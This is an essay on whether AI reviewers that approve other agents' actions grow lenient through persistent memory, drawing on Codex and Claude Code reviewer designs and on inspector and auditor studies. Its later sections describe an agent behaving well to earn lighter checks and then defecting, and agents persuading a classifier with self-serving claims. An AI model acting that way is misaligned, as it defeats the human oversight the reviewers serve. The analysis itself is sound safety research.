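# Do AI reviewers go easier on agents they remember? Persistent memory, repeated interaction and independent review

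## What an AI reviewer remembers between reviews

An AI reviewer is a language model that approves, scores or blocks the actions or outputs of another AI agent. The agent is usually also a language model, running in a loop with tools that let it edit files, execute commands or send data over a network. Companies that sell such agents at first relied on people to approve the agents' actions, but people tire of doing this. Users of the coding agent Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many of them stopped reading closely what they approved.

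Nobody expects an AI reviewer to get bored as a human inspector might, but it may become more lenient towards an agent it reviews repeatedly. Field studies suggest that repeated dealings with the same party can soften human inspectors' judgement, and an AI reviewer may check the same agent hundreds of times in a day. Whether earlier reviews can affect later ones depends on what engineers have built the software around the model to carry over.

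### The context window and the ways around it

A language model works only from its training and the text it is given. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software assembles a prompt and converts it into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model then produces more tokens, which the software turns back into words or into a command to run. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can use in one such call. The call does not change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from it.

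The model in Codex appears to remember a chat because Codex resends the whole conversation at each turn, with the latest message at the end. OpenAI's API lets a request refer back to a stored response, but Codex did not use this option when Bolin wrote, mainly so that every request could stand alone and customers who forbid data storage could still use the product. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the list of messages with a shorter one that represents it. Each request is "stateless" in the sense that the server does not rely on a stored conversation, but the model answering it may still have hours of its own history in its input.

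For oversight, a stateless reviewer is one that keeps nothing from one review to the next. If it approved forty of an agent's requests this morning, it has no record of them when it reviews the forty-first. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, points out that statelessness simplifies a safety argument, because the past does not matter if the present prompt is clean and the present actions are authorised. The survey argues that this reasoning fails once stored state can license later behaviour. It is concerned with agents that act, but an old approval in a reviewer's context is a direct example of stored state that might also license later behaviour.

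Earlier reviews can influence later ones in several ways. The simplest is one long session, in which the software adds each new request to the same conversation. Another is a verdict log, which records the reviewer's earlier approvals, rejections or scores and which the software pastes into later prompts. A developer could also have the reviewer keep notes on a named agent ("careful with tests, tends to ask for more network access than it needs"). Such notes are the closest equivalent to a human inspector's impression of a firm, and they have the same main defect, which is that the conclusion remains after the evidence for it has gone. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence merely because the search system retrieves it more strongly. The software can also retrieve past cases that resemble the present one, possibly about different agents. Finally,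 a developer can retrain the reviewer on its past verdicts.

Persistent memory is text or other stored state that outlives a session and that software later puts back into the model's context. A long session counts as persistent memory only once someone saves it to disk and reloads it after a restart.

A stored permission differs from a verdict log because a program applies it by matching patterns, while a model reading a log has to judge how much an old approval still matters. *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a GitLab plan now on pause, proposed saving a human user's approvals to a file that GitLab's coding assistant would read at the start of each session. The file would sort actions into those to allow, those to ask about and those to deny.

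### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within a set folder and run local commands. Anything beyond that needs approval. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot, labelled illustrative, of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and went ahead unreviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

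An approval rate of 99% doesn't by itself show that the reviewer is lenient, because many of the requests were routine network calls or short scripts. On synthetic cases that OpenAI built to be dangerous, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions (unintended data transfers, weakened security settings, irreversible operations) and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. But with an approval rate of 99%, a reviewer that can look back on its own verdicts will see about a hundred approvals for every denial.

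According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer receives the exact request and a compact transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and outputs. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The documentation does not list earlier reviews among the material the reviewer receives.

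The open-source code shows more clearly what the reviewer remembers, and the developers changed this within days. Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* (2026), which lists one OpenAI engineer's contributions, includes a change of 16 March 2026 to the reviewer, which the code calls Guardian. Until then, each approval had started a fresh reviewer. Cunningham made one reviewer session serve many approvals, mainly for speed. He had the software wipe the session's history before each review so that earlier decisions would "not leak into later approvals", and added a test to check this. By 20 March the software no longer had this rule. Another of his changes, *Add guardian follow-up reminder (#15262)*, concerns a reviewer that keeps its earlier reviews in context, and its test fails if the second request doesn't include the rationale from the first review.

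The reminder reads, "Use prior reviews as context, not binding precedent," and instructs the reviewer to follow the workspace's policy. It adds that if the user explicitly approves a previously rejected action after learning the concrete risks, the reviewer should treat the action as authorised and rate its risk low or medium. The software inserts this text between the old verdict and the new request as a developer message, which carries more weight than a user's message in the ranking Bolin describes. The old verdict stays in place as the model's own previous answer, with a risk level, a score from 0 to 100 and a rationale. The reviewer is therefore continuing a conversation in which it has already taken a position, rather than consulting a neutral table of past decisions.

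Neither change came with an explanation for the reversal. One plausible reason is that users can override a refusal, and a reviewer that has forgotten its refusal cannot easily tell that the user has since heard the risks and accepted them. Another is to save computation. Bolin explains that OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only when a new prompt begins with exactly the text of the old one, so adding to a conversation takes less computation than starting a new one. A later change to the reviewer is consistent with this. According to *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026), an article on the independent Codex Knowledge Base blog, in April OpenAI stopped resending the whole transcript at each follow-up review and began sending only what was new since the last one. This saves computation but makes the old reviews harder to remove, because the reviewer now depends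 on the same running conversation to know what the agent did earlier.

The reviewer's memory has since become more durable. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026), from the same blog, describes a September change that preserves the reviewer's history when the software compacts the conversation, restarts or resumes a session. If the user rolls the session back, the software also deletes the approvals for the undone work from the history. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026) reports that in the full release the history also carries over to a fork, a copy of the session that continues separately. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* mentions reusing the reviewer's history for "direct reviews" in a line next to the release of 18 November 2026.

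These accounts are in some tension with the reminder. The blog's author treats the loss of history as a fault because the reviewer then "loses its authorisations" and reviews approved actions again. This suggests that an earlier approval works somewhat like a standing permission, which is more than "context". The blog is a secondary source, though, and may be worded loosely. OpenAI's published results do not help decide this, because Trębacz and colleagues give one figure for each set of test cases and do not compare verdicts made with and without earlier reviews in view. In all of these descriptions, however, the history belongs to a single thread and its forks, so the reviewer starts afresh on a new, unrelated task.

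### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's equivalent, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, receives less information. It checks each action that the product's fixed rules have not already allowed. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons explicitly about whatever the first stage flags. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software strips out the agent's prose and the tool results.

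Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the classifier because they can contain planted instructions, and withholds the agent's prose because it might persuade the classifier to approve an action. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent claims that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. The agent under review is then, in effect, supplying a history in its own favour. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through, but without the user's messages it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

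Anthropic's published material doesn't say explicitly whether the classifier receives its own past verdicts. It very probably doesn't see its refusals, because they return to the agent as tool results, which the software removes before the classifier reads the transcript. The classifier would therefore see what the agent had tried earlier in the session, but not which attempts it had blocked. The software counts refusals separately, and after three in a row or twenty in total it stops the agent and calls in a person. Codex has a similar cut-off at three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews of a turn. With a simple counter, a system can therefore act on an agent's past refusals even if the reviewing model has no record of them.

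An earlier approval can make a reviewer more lenient even if it keeps no log of its verdicts, as long as the transcript contains some trace of that approval. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged consent. Sometimes it took approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is.

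Later figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), look more favourable. In the study it describes, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session and met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat however long the session had run. One would expect a flat rate from a reviewer that cannot see its own past approvals. The study is weak evidence for that explanation, though, because Anthropic did not test a version that could see them, and a blatantly dangerous command is easy to keep blocking.

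By then the classifier was also receiving more information than at launch, including whether a repository is public and whether a destructive command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic added much of this information after the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The extra context helped, although the agent's own prose had hurt the classifier's performance. The additions were facts about the environment that the software could check for itself.

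### Cultural capture and the stateless reviewer

A reviewer that has a history with an agent might be subject to what scholars of regulation call cultural capture, in which an overseer comes to share the outlook of those it oversees. The overseer may sincerely believe throughout that it is serving the public. James Kwak, a legal scholar, described the process in "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), a book chapter on how American financial regulators came to see matters much as the banks did. Older theories of regulatory capture focused on material inducements, such as political money or the prospect of a well-paid job, but cultural capture can happen without bribes or threats.

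Kwak proposed three mechanisms. The first is group identification, in which regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group. The second is status, in which they defer to people they see as their social or intellectual superiors. The third is relationship networks, in which they favor people they know, have dealt with before and will have to deal with again.

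Group identification and status could both influence a reviewer whose context is empty. Even in its first review of an agent, a model might rate an output more highly because it resembles the model's own writing, or give way to a request that invokes a senior engineer. Both effects need only the text under review and the model's training. The relational channel, the part of cultural capture that works through repeated dealings between particular parties, requires the reviewer to recognise a party it has met before and to have some record of how those dealings went. A stateless reviewer has neither, so approving an agent's work many times does not change how well disposed it is to that agent.

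For memory to make a reviewer favour a particular agent, it has to supply both a record of past dealings and a way to tell which agent they were with. Kinds of memory differ in how much of each they provide. Past cases from a mix of agents give the reviewer something like precedent, but no familiarity with any one of them. A verdict log without names may pull the reviewer towards its earlier answers without making it favour anyone in particular. Notes on a named agent supply both the record and the identity, as does a long Codex-style session, where names are unnecessary because every earlier request came from the same agent. Retraining could build in a leaning towards an agent whose habits the model can recognise, and clearing the context would not remove it.

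Even then, an AI reviewer only partly resembles Kwak's regulators. A regulator wants the people they regulate to think well of them and expects to meet them again soon. A file of old verdicts records past dealings with an agent, but it doesn't give the reviewer that desire or expectation. Memory makes the relational channel possible for an AI reviewer, but experiments would have to show whether a model then behaves as though it had a relationship.

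Some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on what AI reviewers remember. In "Applying superintelligence without collusion" (2022) and "The Open Agency Model" (2023), Eric Drexler argues for dividing work among separate AI roles, so that some models propose plans and others evaluate them before people decide. This division provides a check only if the evaluator bases its verdict on the plan itself, so it in effect assumes a fresh judgement each time. An evaluator that remembers many rounds with the same planner could base its verdict partly on that history, and over repeated rounds the two can come to accommodate each other without ever agreeing to.

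## What repeated contact does to human inspectors

An inspector who returns to a site tends to report fewer problems there than a newcomer would. There are at least four possible explanations, including that the inspector has become too friendly with the people who run the site, and we can't tell them apart from a count of violations alone.

The site may really have improved because the owner fixed the problems in the last report. The inspector may have become habituated, and so either stopped noticing familiar conditions or started carrying out the visit by routine. They may feel personal loyalty to the people on the site and want to spare them trouble. Or the two sides may have begun to exchange favours tacitly, with the inspector overlooking something now and expecting a favour later. Only loyalty and the exchange of favours depend on the relationship itself, as Kwak's relational channel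 does, since an inspector can become habituated to a site even if they dislike its managers.

A change of inspector helps to distinguish real improvement at a site from leniency by the inspector. A new inspector should also see the improvement if it is real, but should find more problems if the previous inspector had become lenient, for whatever reason.

### Restaurants and factories

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) compared new inspectors' reports on Florida restaurants with the previous inspectors' reports from a second visit. After adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness and priorities, Jin and Lee found that the new inspectors reported 13–18% more violations.

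Real improvement can't easily explain this, because a restaurant that has been getting cleaner should not look dirtier when a different inspector visits. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay closer attention on a first visit than on later ones. Loyalty is also possible, because a violation count can't show whether the earlier inspector missed a problem or saw it and left it out. But the comparison is with an inspector's second visit, and one earlier meeting is not much of a basis for loyalty.

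There is more evidence from factories, but it shows a smaller effect. Brands that buy clothes, toys and electronics from suppliers abroad often pay an auditing firm to check the suppliers' working conditions against a code of conduct. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the largest such firms, which asked to remain anonymous. The auditors answered the same yes-or-no questions everywhere, about matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and blocked emergency exits.

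Across audits of the same factory over time, teams found 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before. The average audit found 6.5 violations, so a returning auditor lowered the count to about 6.2.

Short and colleagues had to adjust for how many times a factory had been audited, because later audits found fewer violations whoever carried them out. Compared with a factory's first audit, its second found nearly one fewer violation, its third 2.2 fewer and its fourth 2.8 fewer. The drop from the first audit to the fourth is about ten times as large as the one associated with a returning auditor, and would have obscured it without the adjustment. The larger drop is not necessarily all real improvement, since factories may also have learned to hide violations. The auditing firm ran courses on detecting manipulated payrolls, which suggests that some factories did.

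Knowing a factory also had a different effect from experience in the job. Teams with more training or longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though the gain from length of service tailed off with the years. The returning auditor's lower count therefore seems tied to the particular factory rather than to general fatigue, which would be expected to make veterans report fewer violations too. The effect is still modest compared with that of who paid. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for them than when the buyer did.

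The firm did not assign auditors at random. Its managers said they chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, none of which has an obvious connection with how many violations a factory has. Short and colleagues concede that an unmeasured factor could still have influenced the results. They also count a team with one returning member out of three the same as a team that returns in full, which may hide a stronger effect.

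The researchers began with two possible explanations for why returning auditors might find fewer problems. The auditors might concentrate on the problems they highlighted last time and miss new ones, or they might come to see things as the factory's management does. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with their data. Their interviews also suggest a more mundane possibility, that returning auditors find less because they spend less time on the audit. Several managers of auditing firms regarded a returning auditor as an advantage because someone who knows the building and the staff can finish sooner, which makes the audit cheaper.

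### Recalls of medical devices

Both of these studies measure what inspectors wrote down. George Ball, an operations researcher, objected to this measure in an interview with Today's Medical Developments, an industry magazine, because inspectors may record fewer problems when conditions improve. He and his colleagues instead studied what happened after the inspectors left.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched 4,767 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with 2,863 recalls of medical devices from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. The hazard of a later recall (roughly, its likelihood at any given moment) was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. If repeat visits had brought fewer findings because the plants were improving, recalls should have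 fallen.

Inspection results also became less informative. In the study's online appendix, a plant whose inspection ended with no action required had a recall hazard about a quarter lower than a plant facing official action, the most serious result. Each further visit by the same investigator removed roughly half of that difference. A clean report therefore gave much less assurance when the investigator had inspected the plant before.

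The appendix shows no detectable link between an investigator's earlier visits to a plant and the chance of an official-action result. This doesn't rule out leniency over smaller matters, but it makes it less convincing that investigators were protecting plants out of friendship. Perhaps they were as severe as before but had become worse at identifying the plants that deserved it.

Ball and his co-author Enno Siemsen explain the problem differently. Ball wrote in The Conversation that inspectors become complacent as they get to know a plant and its people. Siemsen suggested in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, that familiarity may allow the plant to relax its standards. On that reading, the change is partly in the plant, because its managers have learned what the investigator looks at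 and take less care over the rest.

In the appendix's results, the link between repeat visits and recalls depended on whether a colleague had inspected the plant in between. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also carried out the plant's previous inspection, and the recall hazard rose by about 22% with each such visit. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard was about 40% lower with each return. Knowing the plant may therefore have been an advantage after a colleague had inspected it.

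Loyalty is a poor explanation for this, since an investigator who likes the plant's managers would presumably still like them after missing one inspection. Habituation is a better explanation. FDA inspections normally come about two years apart, so an investigator who skips a turn has been away for about four years and may look at the plant afresh. The report from the colleague who inspected in between may also point out things the first investigator had stopped noticing. A colleague's visit would disrupt an exchange of favours too, because the colleague might find a problem the first investigator had agreed to overlook, which would be awkward for both sides.

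The 57% figure depends on a small group, since only 423 visits were of the interrupted kind and only 171 visits in the whole dataset were an investigator's third to a plant. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. It could have sent investigators back to plants they knew because those plants were in trouble, but the appendix gives little sign of this. Neither a plant's recent recalls nor its last inspection result predicted how well its investigator knew it. Recalls are also a less objective measure than they look. Ball points out in The Conversation that firms issue nearly all of them voluntarily and that managers have a good deal of discretion over when to do so, although he has also called recalls hard to manipulate.

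Ball and his colleagues considered two remedies. Under rotation, no investigator would inspect the same plant twice. Under sequencing, an investigator could return, but never for two inspections in a row. INFORMS reports an estimate that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. This estimate is projected from the statistical association, and nobody has tested it by changing assignments. If the result on interruptions holds up, sequencing looks like the better policy, because the FDA would keep what its investigators know about each plant.

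### Favours between people who expect to meet again

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole explained how supervisors can become lenient without any friendship. An owner hires a supervisor to find out something about a worker that the owner cannot observe, such as whether the job was easy. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which they can hide but not invent. If the proof would cost the worker money, the worker will pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for a damaging report as the worker would pay to suppress it, which makes honest supervision more expensive. The owner can also make the worker's pay depend less on the report, so that the worker gains less from hiding it.

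Tirole assumed that the supervisor and the worker would keep their bargain. No court would enforce it, so the most likely reason for them to keep it is that they will deal with each other again.

A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose an inspector's silence is worth *v* to a plant at each inspection, and the plant afterwards returns a favour that costs it *k*. The favour might be a consulting job for a relative, or just a warm word to the inspector's superiors. The plant already has its clean report by then, so it could keep the favour to itself. If it does, the inspector will report everything from then on. Let *p* be the chance, after each inspection, that the same inspector comes back. A plant that returns the favour pays *k* now and can expect future gains of *p*(*v* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), so it keeps its side of the bargain as long as

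*k* ≤ *p*(*v* − *k*)/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *k* ≤ *pv*.

If silence is worth $10,000 to the plant and a favour costs it $3,000, the bargain holds as long as the chance of meeting again is at least 30%. If the agency never sends the same inspector twice, *p* is zero and the plant has no reason to return any favour that costs it something. The inspector can foresee this and so has no reason to stay silent.

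David Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) models collusion between a regulatory agency and the industry it oversees as a repeated relationship. The two cannot sign a contract to collude, but each can punish the other later for breaking an informal agreement. Such agreements become easier to sustain as the relationship continues, so the agency becomes more open to capture as it ages. In the model, the legislature's best response is to give the agency less discretion and stricter rules over time, even though the agency can then make less use of what it knows.

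Loyalty and exchange would affect an inspector's last visit differently. An inspector who is lenient out of fondness for a plant's managers may be just as lenient on the last visit, or more so, but one who is lenient only in return for future favours has no reason to be once both sides know they won't deal with each other again. Factory and restaurant inspectors don't usually have a fixed leaving date, but financial auditors often do.

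### What a new auditor doesn't know

Financial auditing also supplies the main evidence against treating familiarity as a danger. In *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures* (2002), Geiger and Raghunandan studied companies that went bankrupt and found that the last audit report before bankruptcy was more likely to lack a warning in the early years of an engagement than in later ones. Carcello and Nagy, in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in the first three years of an engagement, and did not find that long engagements made them more likely.

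The usual explanation is that a new auditor does not know the client. Until they learn how the business makes its money, which figures depend on guesswork and which explanations from management are plausible, they rely heavily on management to tell them. Someone new to a business can spot a blocked fire exit as well as anyone, and perhaps better, but will find it much harder to tell that the company's estimate of its bad debts is too low.

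This evidence has its own selection problem, because companies do not change auditors at random. Some switch because the old auditor was about to object to something, so the early years of an engagement may contain more failures partly because they contain more troubled companies. Even so, failures do not clearly rise late in long engagements, which counts against the view that familiarity always does harm.

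Most of these studies measure how long an audit firm has kept a client, but the people doing the work can change during that time. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Carey and Simnett studied the individual partners who sign off audits, using Australian data from before partner rotation became compulsory. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to express doubt about whether a struggling company would survive. They did no worse on another common measure, signs of manipulated earnings in the accounts.

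The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner on a US public company's audit to hand over after five years. The firm can stay and keep its working papers, which record what earlier teams checked and concluded. Rotating partners therefore ends the personal relationship but keeps most of the record, while rotating firms loses much more of what the auditors know. Short and colleagues note that most calls for rotation in financial auditing have concerned firms, and that a few schemes in other fields also require firms to rotate. California, for example, makes companies covered by its greenhouse-gas rules change their verification company every six years.

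The evidence mildly favours compulsory partner rotation. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang examined audits in China, where they could see how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's final year and again in the new partner's first year. The second increase is expected, since a new partner may notice problems the previous one missed. The first is more revealing, because the departing partner had known the client for years and presumably liked it no less than before. Lennox and colleagues suggest that departing partners may have been more careful because a colleague would soon read their files. The economic theory also predicts this increase when a relationship has a known end, though a rise in one year can't show that the partner had been trading favours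 before.

Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017) that U.S. companies did not misstate their accounts less often after a new audit partner arrived, but they did discover and announce more past misstatements. A new partner who has the old files seems able to find errors that the previous one passed, without the early failures that worry critics of firm rotation.

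### What each explanation requires

Personal loyalty requires feelings, or at least a lasting concern for a particular person's welfare. An inspector who reads that a plant passed its last three inspections may think well of the plant, but that opinion is inferred from evidence and could be sound. It becomes loyalty when the inspector goes easier on the plant than the evidence warrants because of who runs it.

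People can exchange favours without liking each other, but a record of past dealings is not enough to keep the exchange going. Each party must also expect to meet again and want something the other can provide later. An inspector with a perfect memory but no career to advance and no interest in the next visit has no reason to trade favours.

Real improvement requires nothing from the inspector. A record of earlier problems helps confirm it, because someone who knows what was wrong last time can check whether it is still wrong.

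Habituation covers two processes. One is boredom and fatigue, which affect only inspectors who can tire. The other is the narrowing of attention that Short and colleagues describe, in which an auditor looks first at the problems found last time. This requires only the last report, so it could affect an auditor who had never visited the factory but had read a colleague's file. If so, replacing the auditor would not prevent it as long as the new one began by reading the old findings. An AI reviewer that starts from its verdict log is in the same position, even if it is incapable of loyalty and has nothing to gain from the next review.

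## When a good track record justifies a lighter check

Some leniency toward a familiar agent is reasonable. If an agent has run a company's database updates for a year without losing any data, its next update probably needs less scrutiny than a new agent's. Only a reviewer with memory can tell the two agents apart, but it may also give the record more weight than it deserves.

### Trust and deference

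Trust here means that a reviewer checks an agent less because it estimates a lower chance that the agent will cause harm. Skipping checks for lack of time isn't trust, and neither is a good opinion of an agent if the reviewer still checks it as closely as before.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust by reduced checking alone. This is useful with language models because an observer can count how often one party checks another without knowing either's internal state. But to judge whether trust is justified, we also need the estimate, because a reduction in checking can't be accurate or inaccurate by itself.

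Deference means accepting the agent's judgement in place of one's own. It differs from trust most clearly when the reviewer finds something wrong with an action. A trusting reviewer may check fewer actions but still rejects a bad one when it sees it, whereas a deferential reviewer assumes the agent had a good reason. A reviewer can fairly use an agent's record to help decide an ambiguous case, but the record is a poor reason to overlook a clear fault.

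### The argument for relaxing

The argument that a reviewer should relax after a clean history needs each of these premises to be at least roughly true:

- Checking uses time, money or computation that the reviewer could spend elsewhere.
- The agent has stable tendencies, so its past conduct is a guide to its future conduct.
- If the agent had caused harm, the record would probably show it.
- The agent under review is still the one that earned the record.
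- The next task resembles the earlier ones in difficulty and in what is at stake.
- The agent did not behave well just to earn a lighter check.

If they hold, harm is less likely than it first seemed, so each check prevents less of it on average. Once the harm a check is expected to prevent no longer justifies the resources it takes, the reviewer should make fewer checks.

### What a hundred clean episodes show

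Suppose an agent is either reliable and never causes harm, or harmful and causes it at random in 5% of episodes. The reviewer initially considers both equally likely. It then reviews 100 of the agent's episodes and finds no harm in any of them.

Bayes' rule tells us how far to revise the odds. We multiply the starting odds that the agent is harmful by the probability of this record from a harmful agent, divided by its probability from a reliable one. A reliable agent always produces a clean record. If the reviewer notices a share *d* of all harms, a harmful agent gets through one episode without a discovered harm with probability 1 − 0.05*d*. After *n* clean episodes, the chance that the agent is the harmful type is therefore

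(1 − 0.05*d*)ⁿ / [1 + (1 − 0.05*d*)ⁿ].

For 100 episodes this gives:

| Share of harms the reviewer notices | Chance that the agent is the harmful type | Chance of harm in the next episode |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| Half | 7% | 0.4% |
| None | 50% | 2.5% |

The record itself looks identical in all three cases.

How much a reviewer can relax checks after a good record also depends on the stakes. Suppose a check costs $1 and would catch any harm, and each harm costs $1,000. Before the agent has a record, a check prevents $25 of harm on average. After 100 clean episodes in which the reviewer would have noticed any harm, a check prevents only about 29 cents of harm on average, so it is no longer worth making for that purpose. If each harm costs $100,000, the same check prevents about $29 of harm, and the reviewer should keep making it.

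A reviewer rarely knows what share of harms it notices, so a long run without findings should make it somewhat more confident in the agent but less confident in its own ability to notice harm. Suppose the agent has an even chance of being harmful, and the reviewer is equally likely to notice every harm or none. After a hundred episodes without findings, the chance that the reviewer notices no harms rises from a half to about two thirds. The chance that the agent is harmful falls only to about a third, and more such episodes can't bring it below a third.

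### Approvals and verified outcomes

A verdict log is weaker evidence than it looks because it consists of the reviewer's own approvals. The reviewer approves an action when it finds nothing wrong, so any error it misses is also logged as a success. For example, each overeager action that Anthropic's classifier let through in testing would have appeared in such a log as an approval. A reviewer that treats forty approvals as forty safe outcomes assumes that it caught every harm.

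A verified outcome is a finding, independent of the reviewer's verdict, about what happened. It might come from tests run after a code change, or from a person who audits a random sample of approved actions. Such a check is most useful when it can catch what the reviewer misses, so a second copy of the same model is a weak choice. Recalls served a similar purpose in Ball and his colleagues' study of medical-device plants.

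Verification also takes time. A leaked password may do no visible damage for months, so the newest entries in a log are usually the least verified.

Lighter checking makes the problem worse. Suppose the reviewer notices half of all harms over the first 100 episodes, and all 100 look clean, which leaves a 7% chance that the agent is harmful. The reviewer then relaxes and notices only a tenth of harms over the next 100, which also look clean. The chance falls to 4.6%. Someone who reads the log of 200 clean episodes and assumes that the reviewer noticed half of harms throughout will put it at 0.6%, about seven times too low. If the reviewer takes the longer log as a reason to relax further, each new entry will be weaker evidence than the one before. If it stops checking altogether, new entries will add no evidence.

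To avoid this, the reviewer needs a record of how closely it examined each episode. If it fully checks one episode in ten, chosen at random, about 100 of 1,000 approvals are informative. The selection has to be unpredictable, because an agent that could predict which episodes would be checked could behave well only in those.

### Good conduct as an investment

The example assumes that a harmful agent causes harm at random. An agent that would gain from a lighter check might behave well until it got one. Economists have studied this problem in firms that build reputations, though in the best-known case the reputation is for aggression.

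A chain store faces a series of possible rivals, one in each town. If a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. In any single town, sharing is cheaper. The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out that a rational store would share in every town. It has no reason to fight in the last town, because there are no more rivals to scare off. The last rival knows this, so fighting in the second-to-last town wouldn't deter it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

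In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) changed this story by supposing that the rivals see a slight chance that the store enjoys price wars. This gives an ordinary store a reason to fight early on, because surrendering once would reveal that it is ordinary and encourage the other rivals to enter. Kreps and Wilson call the cost of fighting "a worthwhile investment". If a rival would gain as much from an unopposed opening as it would lose in a price war, believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store enjoys fighting is enough to keep rivals out while more than ten towns remain.

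Here, careful work plays the role of the price war, and a lighter check plays the role of the rivals staying away. An agent that would rather cut corners will work carefully for as long as the reviewer's good opinion is worth more to it than the shortcut. During that time it behaves exactly as a reliable agent would, so its clean record is no evidence of which type it is, even if the reviewer notices everything. In Kreps and Wilson's model, the rivals' estimate of the store stays the same in the early rounds and can change only near the end, when an ordinary store would sometimes give way if challenged.

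This has some benefit for the reviewer, because the agent has to work carefully to earn the reputation. But the arrangement depends on a single lapse seriously harming the agent. Kreps and Wilson observe that reputation seems to be more powerful when it is more fragile. If a reviewer excuses a serious lapse because the agent had a long clean record, the agent has less reason to avoid the next one.

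Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, describe a reputation as the beliefs that others hold about a party's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behavior. They find that the more often a firm can use its reputation, the more that reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to build it. An agent that is reviewed hundreds of times a day could use its reputation very often, so even a small benefit from each lighter check might make a long period of good conduct worthwhile.

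An agent with a good reputation may eventually gain more by exploiting it than by keeping it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who has to decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. That person becomes credible through reliable service, and in some situations then does best by taking advantage of that credibility. Deception is most valuable when the stakes are high, but using a means of deception usually exposes it. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, therefore examines when a government should risk a means of deception, such as a double agent, and when it should save it for a more important event. He suggests that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. A reviewer could make the same mistake by relying on an agent's clean record on small tasks when checking a high-stakes one.

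Perret and colleagues model both sides of this problem with repeated games. One strategy checks its partner every round until the partner has built up enough of a cooperative record, and then checks only at random. If it detects a defection, it goes back to checking every round permanently. A rival strategy cooperates until it has earned that trust and then defects every time. Perret and colleagues compare the rival to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

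Their formulas show how much the random checks matter. In a game of about 50 rounds where trust takes three rounds to earn, a partner that checks a quarter of the time will suffer about four defections on average before it catches one. If it checks 4% of the time, it will suffer about 21.

These models assume a party whose aims extend over many rounds. An AI agent that starts each task with an empty context can't remember its reputation, but it could still produce the same pattern. The same AI model handles every task, so the pattern would appear if the model tends to behave well unless the prize is large.

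### Higher stakes and harder tasks

An agent's conduct can change with the stakes even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that language models' attitudes to risk were inconsistent across financial bets of different sizes. A trial in which a model manages $1,000 may therefore not predict how it would manage a customer's retirement savings. Some change may be desirable, since people also tend to be more cautious when more is at risk, but the trial doesn't show whether the model will become more or less cautious.

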